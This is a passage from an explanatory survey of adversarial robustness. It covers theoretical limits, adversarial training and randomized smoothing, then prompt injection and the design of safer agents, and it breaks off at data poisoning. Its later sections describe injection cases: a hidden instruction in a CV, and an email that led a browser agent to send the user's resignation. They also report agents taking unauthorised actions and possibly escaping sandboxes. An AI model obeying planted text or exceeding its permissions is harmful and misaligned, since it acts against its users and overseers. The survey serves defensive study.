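Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area below it. For an error rate of 1%, it is 2.33, and dividing by √500 gives 0.104. The proof sketch in the paper's appendix multiplies distances by √2, which would give 0.147. The main text omits this factor, and distances that Gilmer and colleagues simulated on the sphere match the version without it.

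Higher accuracy adds little distance. To double the distance from 0.104, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors when tested on 20 million more. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any space with "concentration of measure", where any region that holds at least half of the probability is a short distance from almost every point. Suppose the errors hold 1% of the probability and we enlarge their region by a short distance. If the enlarged region held less than half, the points outside it would hold more than half, so they would be close to almost every point, including most of the errors. That is impossible,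 because the enlarged region already contains every point close to an error. The enlarged region therefore holds at least half, and enlarging it again covers nearly the whole space.

One such space consists of inputs whose n components vary independently. An attacker there needs to change only on the order of √n of them. For images made of 3,072 independent, uniformly random brightness values, a bound on sparse changes in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues' *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) implies that if a classifier errs on 1% of images, changing about 170 values is enough to reach an error from 99% of them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an attacker can find such errors in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing time in spaces of this kind.

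All of these results assume that the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained one that makes none on the spheres, which leaves an attacker nothing to find there. It was a simple network suited to the task, and its boundary between the classes is a stretched sphere described by 500 coefficients. All 500 ended up in the correct range when training data was unlimited, but most did not when the network was trained on a million examples, even though its error rate was too low to measure by sampling. Even when training started from a perfect solution, it soon introduced errors, because it kept lowering the average loss while making the worst cases worse.

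### Limits that apply to every classifier

Shafahi and colleagues proved a bound that holds even for a classifier with no errors. On a sphere in n dimensions, take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the sphere. The share of that class that is both correctly labelled and safe from changes of size ε is at most

V × 0.63 × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

where V is the highest density of the class, compared with spreading it evenly over the whole sphere. The proof enlarges the region that belongs to the other labels. Because it covers at least half of the sphere, it soon swallows almost everything. In 500 dimensions with ε = 0.1, at most 10% of a class is safe if it is spread evenly over half of the sphere (V = 2). If the same class occupies only a twentieth of the sphere (V = 20), the formula gives more than 100% and guarantees nothing.

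Pixel values lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, and the corresponding bound for the cube depends even more on how spread out the data are. Suppose a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image. Its density would be 2³⁰⁷² times that of an even spread, and the bound would be uninformative for ℓ2 changes smaller than about 18. Experimenters typically allow changes of up to 0.5. The bound is even weaker when the limit applies to the change in each pixel. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can also avoid the bound, though an attacker could then alter images to make it give that answer.

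In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed instead that a smooth generator turns d random numbers into each image, and that a change to those numbers alters the image by at most L times as much. If no class holds more than half of the images, then for any classifier, at least 83% of images lie within a distance of 2L of an image that it labels differently. After scaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so 2L is relatively small when d is large and L is moderate. A similar argument shows that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many adversarial perturbations, which is a geometric reason why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

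For a generator of CIFAR-10 images with d = 100, they calculated that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by changes of at most a tenth of an image's length. An adversarially trained network failed at the same rate under changes of about 0.2% of the length, some fifty times smaller, so the limit cannot explain why that network was so fragile.

These two theorems also depend on what counts as an adversarial example. Suppose the two classes are the northern and southern halves of a high-dimensional sphere. Almost every point is close to the equator, so an attacker can push it into the other half with a small change, which also changes its true label. A classifier that changes its answer is then correct, but Shafahi and colleagues still count this as a success for the attacker. Mahloujifar and colleagues count only nearby points that the classifier gets wrong, so a perfect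 classifier is never vulnerable under their definition. The two definitions agree when small changes never alter the true label, as people usually assume of photographs. But two large classes on such a sphere can't be far enough apart for that to hold. So if the assumption about photographs is true, the classes must occupy very little of the space, and Shafahi's bound is weakest in that case.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved a version of this. They scale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under attacks of size ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its examples inside a volume of at most

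C × exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. For CIFAR-10 images, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes about 0.009 after scaling, so those examples would have to fit into about a trillionth of that volume. (Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure.)

### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

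Photographs seem to occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's low estimate of the dimension of real photographs also supports this. The bounds for evenly spread data are therefore a poor guide to photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that adding pixels does not in itself make images easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool every classifier. The ℓ2 norm of each image also doubles, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image. In experiments, classifiers for enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels were far more robust than classifiers for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. The researchers attribute this difference to the greater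 variety of the CIFAR-10 images. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, separates proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable from attempts to measure how far a given dataset makes them unavoidable. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made one of the first such measurements. They searched for a region that contains a certain share of the images and into which an attacker could move as few of the others as possible. A classifier that made all its errors in that region would be about as robust as its error rate allows. The table compares these regions with adversarially trained networks that have similar error rates.

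| Images and budget per pixel value | Errors | Error rate without attack | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Constructed region | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constructed region | 14.2% | 29.2% |

The network was close to the estimated limit on MNIST, but concentration of measure explains only part of its failures on CIFAR-10. An error region covering about 6% of CIFAR-10 gave an error rate of only 18% under attack, which would mean a robust accuracy of about 82%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, then found regions that allow a robust accuracy above 93% at the same perturbation budget. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of the vulnerability of current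 image classifiers.

However, these regions need not resemble the mistakes of any real classifier. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give the example of two overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The most robust place to put errors is deep inside one cluster, on the side away from the other, where inputs are easiest to classify, but real classifiers make their mistakes near the border. Human labellers tend to disagree on the images that the best networks get wrong, so Zhang and Evans considered only regions of images with high disagreement. The resulting limits on robustness were much lower. These limits apply to classifiers that find the same images difficult as today's networks do, but a new method might find different images difficult.

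### Accuracy against robustness

Besides the theorems about where errors lie, which use concentration of measure, a second family concerns the evidence a classifier needs to be accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a simple distribution to study this. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. There are also d weak features, each following a bell curve with mean η × y and standard deviation 1.

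With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise cancels. But an attacker who shifts each feature by 0.06 turns every mean from 0.03 × y into −0.03 × y, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, whose values are 2 apart.

Their theorem covers every classifier, not only this average. If p is the probability that the strong feature is right, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

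δ × p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and an ordinary accuracy of 99%, accuracy under attack is at most 19%. When an input with the label +1 has a correct strong feature, the attack leaves that feature indicating +1 but makes the weak features indicate −1. The input then looks like an unattacked −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs whose strong feature is wrong make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can mislabel at most a fifth of them. On the rest it must follow the weak features, and so it mislabels the attacked inputs that look the same. Under attack, it is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct, or 19% of the total.

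A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so robustness here means accepting 95% accuracy instead of 99%. More data wouldn't remove this conflict, because the theorem holds even when the distribution is known exactly. The same is true of the conflict in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model.

The theorem shows that no defence can prevent attacks on inputs in general, because such a defence would have to work for every data distribution, and one counterexample is enough to rule it out. If the strong feature is right only half the time, it carries no information, and the theorem limits robust accuracy to 50%, while ordinary accuracy can still be 99.9%. Giving the attacker a smaller budget would not make a general defence possible, because with more weak features, each can be weaker, and a smaller shift reverses them all. The counterexample is a single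 distribution, though, so we can infer little from it about any particular real task.

On other distributions, accuracy and robustness do not conflict. On Gilmer's two spheres, a boundary halfway between them classifies every point correctly and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* constructs a near-perfect robust classifier for such spheres, on which standard neural networks are very hard to make robust. Pal and colleagues prove more generally that if each class sits in its own region and the regions are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of size ε. If a few examples fall outside their region or too near another class, the loss is no greater than their share of the data. The proof assigns to each class every point within ε of its region, but it does not give a way to find the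 regions from examples.

Pal and colleagues also describe a class on a sphere that Shafahi's bound does not constrain. All its points lie within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and they are so concentrated near P that the density there has no upper limit. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the classes, and an attacker who can move each point by at most 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the first class across it.

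*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides any classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and a "boundary error", which comes from inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. A training method can lower one part while raising the other, so a trade-off is possible, but the division doesn't prove that the two must conflict.

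### The number of examples

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learner may need more data to find it than to find one that is only accurate. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for two bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions. Suppose d = 10,000, each measurement averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner who sees one example can use its measurements as the weights of a linear rule. For a new input of the same class, the weighted sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the rule is almost always right.

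The weights are nearly all noise, though, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who shifts each measurement by 0.25 against the sign of its weight lowers the sum by 0.25 × 4 × 10,000, or about 10,000, and the rule does no better than chance. If the learner averages ten examples, the weights contain less noise and their average size falls to about 1.5. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 3,800, and the rule still works.

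In general, the learner needs about ε² × √d examples, where ε is the limit on the change to each measurement. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can manage with far fewer. With fewer than about ε² × √d / log d examples, the expected robust accuracy of any algorithm is barely above 50%.

The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every pixel is either +1 or −1, with a slight tendency towards the pattern of its class. Linear rules again need many more examples to be robust. But if a learner first rounds every pixel to +1 or −1, which erases any change smaller than 1, one example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding this rounding to a network made it nearly as robust against moderate attacks as the best methods of the time. The same rounding would destroy most of the information in a colour photograph. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially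 trained network resisted nearly all attacks on its training images but only 47% of those on new images, which suggests that it needed more data.

### What a finite class of rules guarantees

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved a general positive result in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019). The VC dimension of a collection of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules in d dimensions, it is d + 1. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner that faces no attacker can take enough examples, pick the rule that fits them best, and expect it to do nearly as well on new data as the best rule in the collection.

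This simple method can fail when there is an attacker, even for a collection of VC dimension 1. Montasser and colleagues proved that another method always works, for any data distribution and any set of allowed changes that the learner knows. It combines several rules by a vote, so it learns "improperly", meaning that its answer may lie outside the original collection. Under the same attack, the combination does nearly as well as the best single rule in the collection.

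The number of training examples the proof requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and the theorem puts no limit on computing time. The theorem also compares the learner with the best robust rule, not with the best rule when there is no attacker. On the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues devised, a learner could therefore meet the guarantee and still lose the accuracy that comes from the weak features.

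### Computing time and model size

Training examples may contain enough information to identify a robust classifier even when a computer has no quick way to find it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved that whenever a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find it, given unlimited computing time. They also constructed a task with two labels for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient "statistical query" algorithm can learn one. Such an algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Many standard training methods can work this way because they adjust a model by its average loss.

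The follow-up paper *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction to statistical queries. It relies instead on the standard cryptographic assumption that short random keys can be stretched into long strings that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. In its new task, the robust classifier tolerates changes almost as large as the inputs, but learning is still intractable. These tasks prove that a robust classifier can exist but be computationally infeasible to learn. However, they were designed to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising animals in photographs involves a similar problem.

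Another obstacle is the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), considered models that fit noisy training labels more closely than the true pattern alone would allow. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in its input. For n examples in d dimensions, a model needs at least about

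n × d / L²

parameters, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Their argument again uses concentration of measure. A smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so any one such function has a very small chance of matching the random part of a label, roughly exp(−d/L²). For n labels, the chance is exp(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters offers only about exp(P) different functions, so for one of them to match, P must be at least about nd/L².

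A model with P close to n may have enough parameters to fit the labels, but its L must then be around √d. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so by this rule a smooth fit needs about 150 million parameters. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, concludes from such results that robust training needs a lot of parameters as well as a lot of data.

The law gives only a minimum size, so a model larger than that can still be fragile. A large L shows only that the function is steep somewhere, perhaps far from any real image. The law also applies only to models that fit the noise, which Nakkiran's network didn't do when he ended its training on black and white squares early.

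### What human vision implies

Human vision is the usual counterexample to claims that adversarial examples are inevitable, because changes too small to notice rarely alter which animal people see in a photograph. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs. Pal and colleagues also take human vision as evidence that real photographs occupy small, separate regions of the space of possible images.

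The counterexample is partly true by definition. People supply the labels, so a change that no person notices can't alter what a person would call the picture. A robust rule for those labels therefore exists, except on images where people disagree. But this doesn't show that a network can learn that rule from 50,000 labelled photographs in a reasonable time, and the theorems on data and computing allow for the possibility that it can't.

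Human vision may also be less accurate because it is robust. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision resembles the classifier that relies only on the strong feature and reaches 95% accuracy.

No one has attacked human vision as thoroughly as researchers attack networks, because projected gradient descent requires the exact effect of every pixel on the loss, which nobody can calculate for a brain. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo instead showed people perturbations generated using an adversarially trained network. These still usually stopped people from seeing the original animal, but the ℓ2 budget was sixty times the 0.5 common in tests of networks.

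## Defences against altered inputs and their limits

The theorems rule out a defence that works for every data distribution, but they do not rule out image classifiers much more robust than current ones. Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have withstood strong attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Each protects against only certain changes to an input, and each reduces accuracy, increases computing time or does both.

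### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training still aims for a low average loss, but it measures the loss after an attacker has altered each example. If θ stands for a network's weights and δ for a change within the budget, it looks for the θ that minimises

average of [the highest value of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) that an allowed δ can reach]

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested training on adversarial examples in 2014, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gave the idea its present form. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the search for model parameters that minimise error contains a search for altered inputs that maximise it.

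The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let each brightness value change by up to 8/255 of its range. They take ten steps of 2/255 each, starting from a small random change to the image. The outer update adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes as

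θ ← θ − learning rate × average gradient of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

The new weights have new weak points, so the inner search starts again for the next batch of images.

A ten-step search may not find the worst change, so adversarial training doesn't prove that a network is robust. The 2017 paper argued that a network trained against this search would also resist many other attacks, because nearly all practical attacks use the same information about slopes. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites later findings that such networks mainly resist the types of attack used in their training.

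The example of dogs and cats shows when adversarial training penalises a useful non-robust feature. A dog's snout length averages 1 and its fur grain only 0.1. Suppose the attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2. Without an attack, each unit of weight on grain adds 0.1 to a dog's average score. Under attack, a dog's grain averages −0.1, so the same weight lowers the score and raises the loss. A unit of weight on snout length still adds 0.8. Training therefore minimises the loss by using snout length and ignoring grain. If the attacker could only shift measurements by less than 0.1, a dog's grain would still average above zero, and keeping some weight on it would reduce the loss.

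### The price in accuracy and computing

By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, each round of training with the ten-step search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. Giving up useful features also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by accuracy under the AutoAttack set of attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each type of test as of July 2026. The last column gives the average accuracy that robust models lose compared with ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture, where Bunzel found figures for both. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

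| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, robustness to the weaker ℓ2 budget lowers accuracy about half as much as robustness to the ℓ∞ budget, as one would expect if a smaller budget leaves more features usable. The averages may understate the loss, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models trained on additional images, and for ImageNet Bunzel used ordinary networks trained by an older recipe, although better networks were available.

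Progress on CIFAR-10 was fast at first. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) lists a robust accuracy of 44.7% at 8/255 for the most successful defence of its time. The leaderboard record reached 71.1% in 2023, helped by larger networks and tens of millions of synthetic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.7% in 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) then raised it to 75.3% by modifying their trained network so that small variations in its internal values around their averages had less effect. In July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was still from 2024.

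### What more computing could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why the problem remained unsolved even for such small images. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results with the formula

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. With synthetic images as good as real ones, E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

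The formula also shows how to divide a given amount of computing between network size and data. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder did about one point better with the same amount of computing. But the formula predicts that getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the team's best network. Performing 10³⁰ operations on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 would take some 3,000 years. This prediction extrapolates far beyond any network the team trained, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. MeanSparse gained more than a point and a half without retraining the network.

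To find out what the last 10% consists of, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, human accuracy on the full set would average 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

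The study gives a reason to doubt that 100% is the right target at this budget, although three colleagues are a very small sample and CIFAR-10 images are blurry to begin with. Its result is consistent with the experiments in which Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to change which animal people saw.

### A proof by adding noise

Leaderboards measure a network's robust accuracy against attacks that people have already tried, so a better attack can only lower the figure. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a proof shows that the answer stays correct under any attack within the budget, so the network's real accuracy against such attacks can't be lower.

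Randomized smoothing provides such proofs for large networks. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image x, g adds random noise to every brightness value many times over, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method: no change to x with an ℓ2 length below

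R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹ again turns a share of the bell curve's area into a point on the curve, and Φ does the reverse. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because changing x only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the shift. A shift of length r then lowers the share of the leading label from p_A to

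Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

In the example, a shift of length 1 lowers the top class's probability from 99% to about 63% and raises the runner-up's from 1% to about 37%. At a length of 1.16, the two are equal. The classifier f might have such a boundary, so p_A and p_B alone can't justify a larger radius.

In practice, the defender has to estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies. Suppose f gives all of 1,000 copies the same label. A defender who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of error can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5 if p_B is all the remaining probability. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is still only about 1.9. Certifying an image therefore takes much more computation than classifying it once.

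Smoothing gives a useful radius only if f works well on noisy images. If f relies on faint patterns, its answers on noisy copies are close to a coin toss and the radius is close to zero. The need to handle noise pushes f towards robust features. In the dog and cat example, adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the training measurements changes the best weight for snout length from 1 to about 0.8 and the best weight for grain from 40 to about 0.4. Larger values of σ allow larger radii but hide more of the detail that makes a classifier accurate.

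Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by only a third of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. The leaderboard's ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows changes about twelve times as long. Later work has combined smoothing with a diffusion model, which removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it.

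Formal verification is used to try to prove that a network is robust by analysing its arithmetic. Reluplex, an early system for small networks, translates the network into logical constraints and uses a solver to check its robustness. Other systems calculate the range of values that each layer could produce. Vassilev and colleagues consider these methods promising, but they have not scaled well because they require a lot of computation and can handle only some operations.

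### Changes outside the budget

A proof of robustness under one distance measure guarantees little under another. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single brightness value by half its range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 fits the ℓ∞ budget but exceeds the ℓ2 one. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual form of smoothing certifies robustness only to changes up to a certain ℓ2 length. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks with three distance measures and reports failures that a test with only one measure misses.

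Some changes that people barely notice are very large by all of these measures. In a CIFAR-sized picture whose left half is black and whose right half is white, moving the border by one pixel changes 96 values by their full range. The ℓ2 distance is 9.8, almost twenty times the usual budget, though the picture looks nearly the same. A certificate for small ℓ2 changes therefore offers no protection against someone who shifts, rotates or crops a picture.

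Real attackers often use such simple changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than a mathematical search for the best perturbation. In another case, US prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets do not describe changes of this kind.

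### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Most published defences have fared worse than adversarial training and smoothing. Vassilev and colleagues report that one study bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another bypassed 13 defences of various kinds. Several other defences masked the gradients that attackers use to search for errors. This made the errors harder to find but didn't remove them, and researchers found them by other means. Florian Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is essentially as hard as classifying them correctly, so a defence can't avoid the difficulty by only detecting them.

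The min-max problem helps to explain this record, because the attacker searches for δ after the defender has chosen θ. Researchers reverse that order when they test a new defence only against existing attacks, whose designers had never seen the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass published defences for language models. Vassilev and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences before proposing them, but add that this is difficult and slow, so many evaluations are less rigorous.

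### Instructions and data in one stream

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. That text includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email the model reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material the model will process, hoping the model will follow them.

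In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which let website visitors enter commands through a form. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever a visitor types as data. Current language models have no boundary between instructions and data, because they process both as text from which to predict the next token.

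Developers can mark which parts of the text are data and train a model to give priority to its instructions. The model learns this priority from examples, though, so it may fail on wording unlike those examples. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can reword a command. An attacker also doesn't have to keep a hostile email close to a harmless one, so it is unclear which changes a certificate for email should cover. SmoothLLM, a method inspired by randomized smoothing, runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that this method requires several runs for each prompt and may reduce the quality of the output.

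Adversarial training carries over more easily. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using it on an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The company trained a language model to find prompt injections, rewarding it for those that worked, and then trained the agent to resist them. In one attack the model found, an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. The method has the structure of the min-max problem, but a language model searches for the attacks instead of projected gradient descent. It also has the same weakness, because the agent trains only against attacks that the search finds.

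### Whether developers can prevent prompt injection

Vassilev and colleagues wrote in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy that current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques". David C went further, arguing that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

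None of these statements is a theorem. NIST's statement describes current methods. David C's argument is the strongest because it gives a reason, which is that current language models have no boundary between instructions and data. The argument might not apply to a model that processed them separately.

Measured success rates of attacks have varied widely. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published figures in February 2026 showing that a single attack on a model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the added safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

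Later in 2026, The Decoder reported far lower figures for the company's Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results show that resistance can improve a great deal without a clean boundary between instructions and data, but they don't guarantee security. Real attackers adapt, and even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2% could still have produced no successes.

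Even a low attack success rate matters for an agent that reads a lot of content. Anthropic points out that every web page, document and advertisement a browser agent encounters could carry malicious instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate in the company's tests as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". At that rate, an agent that encountered 1,000 attacks would follow about ten of them.

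### Designs that limit the damage

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. If nobody can rule out the trick, the designer can still restrict the permissions. He cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do directly, so it could not open the user's files.

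Ordinary software can enforce such a rule however persuasive the email is. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS also describes, does this with information-flow control. That technique generally labels each piece of data, tracks which results depend on untrusted sources, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on those results. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces.

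The NCSC published interim advice along these lines in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. For riskier uses, it recommended running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task requires. Network connections should be off by default where possible, passwords and keys should expire quickly, and a named person should be able to stop the agent at once. The NCSC warned that an agent might find a flaw in the sandbox itself.

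These designs make agents less useful. An assistant that reads incoming mail and pays the bills in it needs the combination of untrusted text and real authority that the rule on privileges forbids. As a compromise, OpenAI has its agent ask for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email, but this works only if the user reads the request carefully. Restricting what an agent can do also doesn't make what it writes reliable. A hostile web page can still cause a model with no permissions to give its user a false summary.

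## How much error corrupted training data can force

Limiting a model's permissions reduces the harm that a hostile email can do, but it can't repair a model that learned the wrong rule because an attacker wrote some of its training examples. The dictionary attack made SpamBayes useless by contributing 1% of its training messages, but this may reflect a weakness of SpamBayes. To find out how much damage is unavoidable, theorists ask how much error an attacker who controls a share η of the training data can force on the best possible learning algorithm.

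### Two rules that produce the same data

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model in 1985. Each training example is honest with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the attacker supplies it, choosing any input and any label. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state. The learner has to find a rule whose error on honest data is below a target e. (This e is a share of wrong answers, not the perturbation budget ε.) Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can reliably reach the target once

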